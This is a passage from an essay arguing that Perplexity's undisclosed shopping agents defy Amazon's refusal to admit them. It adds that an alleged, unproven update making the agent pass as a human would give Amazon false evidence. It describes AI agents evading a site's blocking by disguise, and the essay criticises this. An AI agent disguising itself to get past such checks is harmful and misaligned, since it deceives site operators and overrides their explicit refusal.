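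But Amazon still can't tell which visits come from agents, and Perplexity benefits from this after being told to stay away. Even if Perplexity deceives nobody by not disclosing its agents, it is still using non-disclosure to defy Amazon's refusal, and it has to justify doing so. Similarly, a guest who announces that he will ignore an invitation's "no dogs" rule deceives nobody, but he still needs a reason to bring the dog.

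Perplexity's alleged update, which is still unproven, would be worse. A company that learns why a site has blocked its agent, and then changes the agent to pass as a person, gives the site operator false evidence to rely on. Its earlier openness doesn't excuse this, because the change works only if the operator's check gives the wrong result.
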